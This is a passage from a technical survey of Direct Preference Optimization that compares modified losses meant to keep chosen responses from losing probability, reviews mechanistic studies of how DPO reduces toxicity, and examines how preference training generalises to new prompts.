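Besides adding a short imitation stage before DPO, developers can change the DPO loss so that the chosen response doesn't lose probability. Training with these modified losses also tests whether that drop in probability is DPO's weakness. If it is, preventing the drop should produce a better model.

### Two weights and three outcomes

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, put most of these losses into one framework. Any loss that depends only on the log-probabilities of the two responses moves the parameters in the direction

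$$d_w\,g_w - d_l\,g_l$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, as before. The gradients come from the model and the data, so the designer of a loss controls only the weight $d_w$ on the positive term and the weight $d_l$ on the negative term. In DPO the two weights are always equal.

The margin can grow while both responses rise, while both fall, or while the rejected one falls and the chosen one holds steady or rises. Chen and colleagues aim for the last of these, although they say that it isn't always best. If the cosine $\rho$ between the gradients is positive, a small step on one pair has this result when

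$$\rho\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\|g_l\|}{\|g_w\|}$$

They call this range the disentanglement band. In the earlier example, the squared gradient lengths were 1 for the chosen response and 4 for the rejected one, and the cosine was 0.6. The rejected gradient is therefore twice as long, and the band runs from 1.2 to 3.33. With $d_l$ fixed at 1, a step has these effects:

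| Ratio of positive to negative weight | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.2 | −2.8 |
| 1.2 | 0 | −2.56 |
| 2 | +0.8 | −1.6 |
| 3.33 | +2.13 | 0 |
| 4 | +2.8 | +0.8 |

The band is narrower when the gradients are more alike. With a cosine of 0.9, it would run only from 1.8 to 2.22. The band also depends on the gradients' relative lengths. If the rejected gradient were half as long as the chosen one instead of twice as long, the band would run from 0.3 to 0.83, and DPO would raise both responses. Extra weight on the chosen response would then raise the rejected one further, so no fixed ratio suits every pair.

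### Extra weight on the chosen response

The simplest protection is to add an SFT term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that the developers of Llama 3.1 and Nemotron-4 both used a term of this kind. The term raises the positive weight to $\beta\sigma(-\beta M) + \alpha$ and leaves the negative weight at $\beta\sigma(-\beta M)$.

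Choosing $\alpha$ is difficult because it stays constant while DPO's own weight shrinks as the margin $M$ grows. Cho and colleagues point out that with common settings, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the SFT term pushes the chosen response up at least ten times as hard as DPO does. The ratio of the chosen response's weight to the rejected response's weight starts at 21, far above the band in the example. With an $\alpha$ of 0.05, the ratio would start at 2 but reach 5.2 by a margin of 20.

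DPO-Positive adds a penalty that applies only when the chosen response is less probable than it was under the reference model:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta_w - \Delta_l - \lambda \max(0, -\Delta_w)\big]\Big)$$

As long as $\Delta_w$ is positive, this is ordinary DPO. Once it turns negative, the ratio of the weights jumps from 1 to $1+\lambda$. But the loss still approaches its minimum if the rejected response's probability goes to zero, as long as the chosen response's probability stays above zero. In a toy test by Cho and colleagues, with four prompts and four possible responses to each, DPO-Positive left the probability of one chosen response almost unchanged and failed to suppress some responses that appeared in no pair.

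Cho and colleagues also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. DPO lowered the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses. DPO-Positive raised the chosen probabilities and lowered the rejected ones, while keeping the model close to the reference. The SFT term also raised the chosen probabilities and lowered the rejected ones, but it drove the chosen ones towards 100% and took the model far from the reference. Training for so many passes on so little data exaggerates the differences, but it makes the tendencies easy to see.

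### A limit on what the rejected response can contribute

Bounded-DPO, which Cho and colleagues propose, removes the incentive to keep pushing the rejected response down. It replaces that response's probability with a mixture of its current and original values:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \Delta_w - \beta \log \frac{\lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

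With $\lambda = 0.5$, the mixture can't fall below half the original probability, so lowering the rejected response's probability can add at most $\log 2$, or about 0.69, to the margin. Any further increase has to come from the chosen response. For the same reason, if a single pair's loss never rises above its starting value, the chosen response keeps at least half of its original probability. But training lowers the average loss over many pairs, so the loss on an individual pair can still rise, and then this guarantee doesn't hold.

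The limit takes effect very early. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the ratio of the weights is $1 + e^{-\Delta_l}$, which starts at 2 and reaches 149 once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 5. The log-probabilities of long responses often change by tens, so Bounded-DPO soon resembles SFT with a weight that shrinks as the chosen response improves.

Cho and colleagues compared the losses on IFEval (instruction following) and GSM8K (mathematics):

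| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Bounded-DPO came first each time, as the diagnosis predicts. But the margins are small and each figure comes from one training run. IFEval has only 541 prompts, so chance alone could shift a score by about two points.

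### Scoring each response on its own

Other losses drop the margin altogether and give each response a weight that depends only on its own probability. One example is DIL, a family of losses derived from imitation learning. Its best-known version is

$$\log\big(1+e^{-\Delta_w}\big) + \log\big(1+e^{\Delta_l}\big)$$

with weights $d_w = \sigma(-\Delta_w)$ and $d_l = \sigma(\Delta_l)$. Suppose that the chosen response has lost 2 in log-probability and the rejected one has lost 5. DPO would still weight them equally. DIL gives the chosen response a weight of 0.88 and the rejected one a weight of 0.007, so training almost stops pushing the rejected response down and works on restoring the chosen one.

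KTO can learn from single responses labelled good or bad, without pairs. In the simplified form that Chen and colleagues analyse, the loss is

$$\lambda_w\,\sigma(-\Delta_w) + \lambda_l\,\sigma(\Delta_l)$$

where developers set $\lambda_w$ and $\lambda_l$. Each weight is largest at the start and shrinks as the response moves in either direction. A chosen response that has lost 5 in log-probability receives less than 3% of its original push, whereas under DIL the push would have nearly doubled. KTO can therefore keep a rejected response from dragging the chosen one down indefinitely, but it does little to rescue a chosen response that has already fallen a long way.

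Scoring the responses separately doesn't guarantee the intended result. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, DIL usually stayed within the band, but DDRO, another loss that scores the responses separately, left it on Pythia-2.8B.

### Reward calibration

The right ratio differs between pairs and changes during training, so Chen and colleagues adjust it as they train. Their method, reward calibration, estimates the lengths of the two gradients and moves the ratio of the weights toward $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$, the middle of the band. It multiplies the positive weight by a factor and divides the negative weight by the same factor. To save time, it measures gradients only near the model's output and averages the estimates over recent steps.

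In the example, the target ratio is 2 and DPO's ratio is 1, so the factor is $\sqrt{2}$. A calibrated step changes the chosen log-probability by +0.57 and the rejected one by −1.13. The margin grows by 1.7 instead of 2.6, so calibration protects the chosen response but separates it from the rejected one more slowly.

Calibration mostly had the intended effect on probabilities. Without it, DPO often lowered the probabilities of both responses in two Pythia models, while CPO, which has an SFT term, tended to raise both. With calibration, the probability of the chosen response more often held steady or rose slightly while that of the rejected one fell. The pattern was similar but milder in Qwen2.5-7B. In Mistral-7B, both probabilities still fell for short periods under calibrated CPO, even though the ratio was mostly within the band.

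The benchmark results are much less consistent. These are average scores over four benchmarks for Pythia and six for the other models:

| Model | Loss | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | DPO | 26.9 | 28.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | CPO | 29.2 | 29.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B | DDRO | 29.6 | 28.3 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 24.3 | 36.4 |
| Mistral-7B | CPO | 35.9 | 36.3 |
| Mistral-7B | DIL | 36.4 | 36.3 |
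| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 44.8 | 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DIL | 43.7 | 45.1 |

The 12-point gain for DPO on Mistral-7B is mostly recovery from a failed run. The model scored 36.1 before any preference training and 36.8 after two passes of uncalibrated DPO, compared with 36.9 with calibration. After one uncalibrated pass, it did no better than guessing on two multiple-choice tests, but its mathematics scores were normal. That looks more like a fault in the run or the evaluation than the gradual effect of likelihood displacement.

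On Pythia, uncalibrated DDRO, the run that left the band, had the highest average in the table. Uncalibrated CPO also beat calibrated DPO, although it tended to raise the probability of both responses. Staying within the band therefore did not predict which model would score best.

The best evidence for calibration comes from open-ended questions. On AlpacaEval 2, the calibrated DPO version of Pythia-2.8B won 70.6% of comparisons with the uncalibrated one. Calibration had less to correct in DIL, where the calibrated version won 51.4%. But Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B at a learning rate more than 300 times the rate they used for Mistral-7B, which may have made uncalibrated DPO unusually damaging. A run with a lower learning rate would show whether the gain came from protecting the chosen responses or from gentler training.

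### SquaredPO

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO* changes the penalty for drifting from the reference model instead of adding anything to the loss. The KL penalty belongs to a family of the form

$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

with $f(t) = t \log t$. This function is smallest at $t = 1/e$, which is the source of the earlier result that a solution may leave responses in the dataset with at most 37% of their reference probability. To rule this out, $f$ must have its minimum at 1 or above. Its slope must also go to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero, or the derivation of a DPO-style loss fails. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* proposes $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which meets both conditions and gives the SquaredPO loss:

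$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\,\frac{\Delta_w}{e^{\Delta_w}} - \beta\,\frac{\Delta_l}{e^{\Delta_l}}\right)$$

This is DPO with a $\beta$ that adapts to each response. If the chosen response's probability halves, its $\beta$ doubles, so any further fall increases the loss more.

The same adjustment applies to the rejected response, so the loss becomes small after very little movement. If the chosen response's probability doesn't change and $\beta = 0.01$, DPO's loss reaches 0.127 when the rejected response's log-probability has dropped by 200, and SquaredPO's reaches it after a drop of about 4. SquaredPO also stops pushing the chosen response's probability up once it is $e$ (about 2.7) times its starting value. Both properties keep the model close to the reference.

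In the main experiment, Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on TL;DR summaries for four passes. Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO. Of the chosen responses that became less probable in DPO's first pass, 99.6% lost more in every later pass. Under SquaredPO, only 4.2% did. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those of the starting model:

| Passes | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
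|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the decline, but its summaries were hardly better than those the model wrote before training. After one pass through the training data, SquaredPO and DPO were nearly equal on general chat benchmarks. The experiments used standard DPO settings, so tuning might help SquaredPO. In *SquaredPO*, a presentation of the same work, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues describe the method as comparable to DPO in performance and more robust to extra training. The condition on $f$ is necessary to prevent displacement, but nobody has proved that it is sufficient.

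### Whether a more probable chosen response means a better model

Shi and colleagues directly tested the assumption behind all these methods. They trained Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, each at six settings. During training they recorded the log-probability of chosen responses from held-out pairs. They also used a reward model to compare the models' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models.

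The best answers usually came from models that gave the chosen responses a middling probability. For both model sizes, a curve fitted the relationship between chosen log-probability and win probability better than a straight line, with about a quarter less error. Combining the highest chosen probability with the lowest rejected probability did not give the best results. When Shi and colleagues added an SFT term to DPO, it made little difference unless it changed the chosen probability, and raising that probability could still make the answers worse.

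This is consistent with Pan and colleagues' finding that higher-quality chosen responses produce better models, because a model can learn from what makes a response better without becoming more likely to write it word for word.

The best probability for chosen responses also seems to depend on the task. Models that gave chosen responses a higher probability did better on two tests of factual recall, while those that gave them a lower probability wrote more varied text. These are correlations across training runs, and changing a setting such as $\beta$ affects more than the chosen probability. Still, they suggest that a higher probability is not always better.

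Shi and colleagues also found a sign that the probability of the chosen responses has fallen too far. They measured how evenly probability was spread over the ten most likely next tokens. As DPO lowered the chosen probability, the spread at first became more even and the answers improved. Later it became less even, often at about the time the answers began to get worse. The researchers suggest that by then other tokens have become more likely than those in the chosen responses. A developer could stop training when the spread starts to become less even, rather than when the chosen probability first falls.

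Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *As Simple as Fine-Tuning*, compared several losses on pairs of the models' own responses. These are some of the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where Arena-Hard is a chat benchmark scored by a judge model, with a correction for length:

| Training | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9 | 78.5 | 62.4 |
| DPO | 60.4 | 70.5 | 56.4 |
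| CPO | 44.6 | 79.2 | 63.5 |
| KTO | 45.4 | 78.8 | 63.7 |
| BNF | 54.8 | 77.0 | 61.4 |

CPO and KTO preserved mathematics and general knowledge, which DPO damaged, but they improved chat less than half as much as DPO did. If falling chosen probabilities were DPO's main problem, CPO and KTO, which counteract the fall, should have done better in chat too. The contrast was much weaker on Mistral-7B, where DPO led CPO and KTO by only about two points on Arena-Hard and barely reduced the GSM8K score.

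The chosen response may need more protection in mathematics because the two responses in a pair are often nearly identical. Suppose two solutions differ only in whether 3 + 5 is 8 or 7, and the model initially assigns both the same probability. After training, it gives 8 a probability of 0.8 and 7 a probability of 0.05. The margin is 2.8, so with $\beta = 0.1$ DPO's weight has fallen only from 0.05 to 0.043. DPO therefore keeps trying to widen the margin almost as strongly as before, although the model has already learned the distinction.

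Mao and colleagues propose a loss called BNF (bidirectional negative feedback) to address this. It scores responses separately, and its downward push on each rejected token shrinks in proportion to the token's probability. On Llama, BNF kept most of DPO's improvement in chat and lost only 1.5 points on GSM8K. It even worked when they removed one response from every pair, so the model never saw both a chosen and a rejected response to the same prompt. The Arena-Hard score was then 49.3, and GSM8K rose to 80.1.

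## What changes inside the model

A model that writes fewer insults after DPO may have lost the ability to write them, kept the ability but stopped using it, or learned to write something new instead. Researchers can't distinguish these possibilities from output probabilities, so they have compared models' internal computations before and after training. The most detailed studies are about toxicity, which a classifier can score automatically.

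### Neurons, probes and directions

A language model keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token it processes. Every layer adds to this vector, and the model predicts the next token from the final version, called the hidden embedding.

Much of what a layer adds comes from its neurons. Neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$, which determines how active it is, and a value vector $v_i$, which it adds to the residual stream $x$ in proportion to its activation $m_i$:

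$$x \;\to\; x + \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \phi(k_i \cdot x)$$

The function $\phi$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks negative ones toward zero. In GPT-2, 3 stays at about 3 and −1 becomes −0.16. A neuron with a positive activation makes the model more likely to write tokens whose vectors point in a similar direction to $v_i$.

A linear probe is a simple classifier applied to the residual stream. Its weights form a direction, and the further the residual stream lies along that direction, the more likely the text is to be toxic. A probe can show that information about toxicity is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers intervene while the model generates text, either by subtracting a multiple of the direction from the residual stream or by copying the activations of selected neurons from the trained model into the original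 one (activation patching).

### Toxic neurons that remain but are less active

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons. They trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments, and it recognised toxic ones with 94% accuracy. They selected the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the probe's direction. The closest ones promoted swear words, insults or sexual terms.

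For DPO, they made 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The chosen continuation was GPT-2's own, taking the most likely token at each step. For the rejected one, they used the probe to push GPT-2 towards toxic text. They tested the trained model on 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke extremely toxic output, and compared DPO with subtracting a direction from the original model:

| Change to GPT-2 | Toxicity | Perplexity |
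|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 |
| Subtracting one toxic neuron's value vector | 0.305 | 23.3 |
| Subtracting the probe's direction | 0.245 | 23.6 |
| DPO | 0.208 | 23.3 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. DPO more than halved toxicity with little damage to general ability, and subtracting a single direction achieved most of the same reduction.

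DPO barely changed the weights. The cosine similarity between old and new parameters was above 0.99 throughout the model, including the toxic neurons. But those neurons were less active after training, because small changes in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the residual stream, away from the neurons' key vectors. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses the model's ability to write toxic text rather than removing it.

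Much of the shift came from neurons that were almost inactive. Their value vectors had mostly moved in the opposite direction to the shift, but because their activations were slightly negative, this movement added to the shift. If a neuron's activation is −0.1 and its value vector moves by −2 along some axis, the neuron's contribution along that axis changes by +0.2.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

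Lee is also a co-author of a later paper that revises this account. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, trained four models with DPO on the same kind of pairs. They then patched the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model, giving them the average activations they had after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by making these neurons less active, patching them should have reproduced most of its effect. These are the toxicity scores, from a different classifier:

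| Model | Original | Toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral and only about 3% in Llama and Gemma. The rest came from small changes in activation across the whole network. Between 52% and 58% of all neurons moved the residual stream away from the toxic direction, and the others partly cancelled this by moving it closer.

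Yang and colleagues divided the neurons that helped into four groups:

| Value vector points | Activation before DPO | Role before DPO | Role after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Adds toxicity | Adds less |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Adds toxicity | Adds less |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Counteracts toxicity | Counteracts it more |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Counteracts toxicity | Counteracts it more |

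Patching all four groups reproduced between 85% and 121% of DPO's effect. The figure could exceed 100% because patching left out the neurons whose changes worked against that effect.

Yang and colleagues patched the neuron groups one at a time, in the order of the table. The two groups that had been adding toxicity account for 81% of the combined reduction in GPT-2 but only 14% in Llama. DPO mostly weakened existing toxic contributions in GPT-2, while in Llama it mostly strengthened contributions that already reduced toxicity. A different order might give different shares, since the neurons affect one another.

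When neurons that point away from toxicity become more active, Yang and colleagues call this promoting "anti-toxicity". This can still amount to teaching the model what to avoid, since some of these neurons have value vectors that point to swear words when reversed, and activating them makes swear words less likely. Sorting neurons into those that point towards toxicity and those that point away from it also depends on treating toxicity as a single direction. When Yang and colleagues used three directions in GPT-2, the same neuron could point towards toxicity along one and away from it along another.

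They also tested their account without using any activations from the DPO models. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by just 1%, up or down depending on the neuron's group. This reduced toxicity to DPO's level or below in all four models, though the output matched ordinary Wikipedia text slightly less well than after DPO.

### A change that acts mainly on unsafe requests

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana et al., 2024) compared SFT, DPO and unlearning in small models trained on an artificial language. Each instruction in this language combined a task with a text to perform it on. Whether an instruction was unsafe depended on the combination, just as "design a bomb" is unsafe but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are not. Safety training taught the models to carry out safe instructions and to respond to unsafe ones with a special token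 that stood for a refusal.

SFT used only the preferred responses. DPO and unlearning also used the rejected ones, and unlearning lowered their probability without the weighting that shrinks DPO's updates. After training, the activations for safe and unsafe instructions formed separate clusters, which were farther apart with DPO and unlearning than with SFT. A higher learning rate also widened the gap, so its size doesn't depend only on the training method.

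The weight changes behind this were small and selective. In the layers Jain and colleagues examined most closely, the changes strongly affected the processing of unsafe instructions and had almost no effect on safe ones. The output of these changes also pointed mostly in directions that the original weights could hardly produce. In this experiment, safety training added a new signal that separates unsafe instructions from safe ones, rather than only turning down an existing one.

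To check that the change causes refusals, Jain and colleagues moved the SFT model's weights further in the direction training had already moved them. The model became safer and still performed well on safe instructions.

A single fixed refusal token is much easier to learn than a good refusal in English. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Llama 2 and Llama 3 when they compared the pre-trained models with the released chat versions. Those chat versions had gone through several kinds of training, so the Llama results can't show what DPO contributes.

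### One added direction or many small changes

Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *D-STEER* that DPO amounts to little more than adding a fixed vector. This may be so if a consistent shift explains much of DPO's effect on toxicity. Their argument starts from the same premise as the embedding theory of Razin and colleagues, that training on a pair of single tokens moves the hidden embedding in the direction $W_w - W_l$.

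This is true for one pair of tokens, but a different pair has a different direction, and most responses contain many tokens. *MetaSteer* (2026), which also treats DPO as adding a direction, makes this argument only for a single next-token comparison and calls the added vector a local approximation. The algebra therefore gives no reason to expect one direction for all prompts.

Raina and colleagues provide better evidence. They used DPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on two dialogue datasets and recorded how its final hidden states changed on new prompts. The cosine between each prompt's change and the average change was mostly between 0.92 and 0.96, so the direction of the average change accounted for roughly 85% to 92% of each change's squared length. But they started from a pre-trained model, so DPO may also have had to teach it to answer like an assistant, and the shared change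 could partly reflect a common way of starting a response.

Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches models to behave as if they held certain values without believing in them. But they measured how hidden states move, which can't establish what a model believes, because a belief might also correspond to a direction in the space of those states.

*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) reports a similarly simple change in Llama-3.2-1B, concentrated in a middle layer. This is weak support because Chaudhury used only 80 preference pairs and compared the pre-trained model with its Instruct version, which differs by more than preference training.

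In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared the weights of released models before and after DPO. DPO left 81.4% of parameters unchanged to within 0.00001 in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter version. SFT left only 6% to 15% of parameters unchanged in the models they examined.

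But the DPO changes were spread over nearly all layers, and their average rank was 99.8% of the maximum. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can produce output. A change that only added one fixed direction would have rank one. A change can be sparse and still have full rank. For example, a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with non-zero numbers only on its diagonal is 99.9% zeros but affects every direction.

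These results may not conflict, because Mukherjee and colleagues counted the directions in which the weight changes could act, while Raina and colleagues measured what happened to hidden states on particular prompts. Many small, independent weight changes can add up to a similar shift in hidden states on most prompts, as they did in GPT-2.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* attributes the sparse changes to cancellation. The DPO gradient is based on the difference between the gradients for the chosen and rejected responses, so much of what the two responses have in common cancels. At the start of training, over 90% of the entries in this difference were close to zero, in models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Mukherjee and colleagues instead emphasise how close the training data is to what the model would already write. If so, sparse changes should not be limited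 to training on pairs of responses, and they also found them in reinforcement learning.

DPO may also change the direction of the features it preserves. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared six preference-training methods on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Most internal features survived DPO, but many of them pointed in new directions. In Llama-3.2 and Qwen3, a linear probe became worse at distinguishing chosen responses from rejected ones after DPO, but better after KTO. The models' scores on a chat benchmark rose only slightly after DPO, from 6.33 to 6.45 for Llama and from 7.35 to 7.39 for Qwen. A less accurate probe therefore doesn't mean a worse model, and the information may still be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect. The study also trained small low-rank additions to the weights,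 so it can't show how widely ordinary DPO would change a model.

### What a surviving ability can show

The toxicity studies are good evidence that DPO can suppress a behaviour without deleting the components that produce it. They are much weaker evidence that suppression is all DPO teaches, because the chosen continuations in the GPT-2 experiment were what the model would have written anyway and gave it almost nothing new to learn.

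The tests also could not detect most of what a model might have learned to do. A model that learned to respond tactfully to an insult would get the same toxicity score as one that changed the subject. Suppression alone is enough to score well on them. *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024) reports that editing the weights using 500 examples reduced toxicity about as much as DPO with 2,000.

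A model can also keep an old ability when it learns something new, just as one that learns to answer in French may still be able to write English. SFT on preferred responses uses no rejected examples, yet in experiments by Jain and colleagues it also produced a small change that acted mainly on unsafe instructions, so that kind of change is not evidence that a model has learned only what to avoid.

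An added direction also can't show whether the model learned to move away from toxic text or towards non-toxic text, because along a single axis these are the same movement. A direction can also represent doing more of something, such as writing section headings, which became more common in Geng and colleagues' experiment.

A better test would train one copy of a model on full pairs, another on the chosen responses alone, and a third on the rejected responses alone. It would then look for internal changes that appear only when the chosen responses are present. Jain and colleagues came closest to this, but they did not train a model on rejected responses alone.

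## Whether the learned behaviour carries over to new situations

Developers can't write a preference pair for every request a model will receive, so preference training is useful only if it also changes how the model handles prompts outside the training data. A model that has learned mainly what to avoid should do worst on those prompts. Penalising a response rules out that response and perhaps others like it, but it may give the model no guidance on prompts where those responses aren't relevant.

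### What remains when one answer is ruled out

Suppose a model has three ways to respond to a request. Training has penalised A. B is just as bad, but no rejected response ever resembled it. C is good. If training removes A and leaves the ratio of B to C alone, the result depends on where the model started:

| | A (penalised) | B (bad, never seen) | C (good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, before | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
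| First model, after | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Second model, before | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Second model, after | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Training had the same effect on A in both models. The first now gives the bad answer more often than the good one, while the second gives the good answer nine times out of ten. The difference comes entirely from each model's prior, meaning what it was inclined to do before training. Cheng's claim that almost any response is acceptable after enough prohibitions holds only if somebody eventually prohibits B.

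The squeezing effect makes the prior matter even more. If training changes only the last layer, two steps of size one against A leave the first model with probabilities of 0.14 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.29 for C. C's share of the probability outside A drops from 40% to 34%, because B started with a higher probability than C and gained more.

A chosen response would help. If C were chosen and A rejected, a step that raised C's score by one and lowered A's by one would change the first model's probabilities to 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. But this works only on a prompt for which somebody has labelled C, and a new prompt has no labelled responses, chosen or rejected. Since neither positive nor negative examples can cover every prompt, the useful comparison is whether negative examples carry over worse than positive ones.

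Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* that a model's prior can determine what it learns from later training. Between pre-training and alignment fine-tuning, they trained models on synthetic documents about a model spec, a written description of how the model should behave. Two models given the same alignment fine-tuning could then adopt different values, depending on which spec the documents had discussed.

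### Ranking responses to new prompts

It is easier to test whether a trained model ranks new pairs of responses correctly than whether it behaves well. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats DPO as a method for predicting preferences. The model predicts that people will prefer the response with the higher implicit reward, meaning the one whose log-probability has risen more, or fallen less, relative to the reference model. The accuracy of these predictions reflects how training has reweighted the responses, not which response the model would write.

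Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, work out how training on some pairs changes the margin of a new one. In their simplest case, every response is a single token and training changes only the last layer. The margin $\tilde M$ of the new pair then grows at a rate proportional to

$$\sum_i \sigma(-\beta M_i)\,\big\langle \tilde y_w - \tilde y_l,\; y_{w,i} - y_{l,i}\big\rangle\,\big\langle \tilde h,\, h_i\big\rangle$$

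The sum runs over the training pairs, and the tilde marks the new pair. Each $y$ is a vector with a 1 in the position of its token and zeros elsewhere, and each $h$ is the hidden state the model uses to answer the prompt. The weight $\sigma(-\beta M_i)$ comes from DPO's gradient.

The first inner product compares the responses. It is 2 if the new pair has the same chosen and rejected tokens as the training pair, −2 if those tokens are swapped, and 0 if the pairs have no token in common. It is 1 if the pairs share only the chosen token or only the rejected one. In this simple model, a shared rejected token therefore helps the new margin as much as a shared chosen token does, so lessons about what to avoid and what to do carry over equally well. Neither carries over to a pair made of tokens that never appeared in training.

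The second inner product compares the prompts. Im and Li used a dataset from Anthropic in which the model is asked whether a statement is something it would say. If training makes the model favour "Yes" after "I prefer to play it safe rather than taking bigger risks", it should also make it favour "Yes" after a new statement about liking secure investments, because the model's hidden states for the two prompts are similar.

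Im and Li also prove a bound on the share of new pairs that the model ranks wrongly. They assume $K$ concepts, such as risk aversion, each with one cluster of statements that fit it and one of statements that don't. With $Q$ training examples per cluster, the simplified bound is

$$2KQ^2 e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}$$

Since an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound is informative only when it is below 1, which takes about 5.6 billion examples per cluster for a single concept. Im and Li also give a tighter version, but the theory is more useful for its qualitative predictions. One is that margins should grow more slowly when the data covers more concepts. When they trained all the parameters of Llama-2-7B on 1 to 16 personas, the margins on new statements did grow more slowly with more personas.

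The proof covers only new examples from the same distribution as the training data. Im and Li warn that the similarities in the formula may mean little for prompts that the training set represents poorly, and those are the prompts that worry critics of negative training.

### New words and new subjects

Several experiments compare DPO with an ordinary reward model on data outside the training distribution. Both learn from the same pairs through the same loss, so if the reward model ranks unfamiliar responses well, learning from contrasts doesn't in itself prevent the learned behaviour from carrying over.

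Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained ordinary reward models and DPO models from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The ordinary reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward in 52% of comparisons on the held-out pairs and in more than 90% on the other datasets. The differences were small, with a mean drop in accuracy of 3% for DPO's implicit reward and a maximum drop of 7%.

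They also changed the prompts and the responses separately, using Gemma-2B. In one test, the models trained on summaries of Reddit posts and then judged summaries of news articles. In the other, the prompts came from UltraFeedback, as in training, but Llama-3-8B models had written the responses. DPO's implicit reward was less accurate than the ordinary reward model in both tests.

The difference also affected what a model wrote. Lin and colleagues continued training Gemma-2B with DPO on its own responses to new prompts, labelled using either an ordinary reward model or DPO's implicit reward. The model's length-corrected AlpacaEval score was 10.1% after the initial DPO stage. Two more rounds raised it to 13.9% with the reward model's labels, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward's.

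Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the gap to how each model computes its score. An ordinary reward model reads the score from a hidden state that represents the whole response. If training changes only the final layer, one step on a pair changes the score of any new response in proportion to

$$\langle h_{\mathrm{new}},\; h_w - h_l\rangle$$

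where $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the hidden states for the chosen and rejected responses. A new response gains if its hidden state resembles the chosen response's more than the rejected one's. Since hidden states tend to reflect meaning, the new response can gain even if it shares no words with the chosen one.

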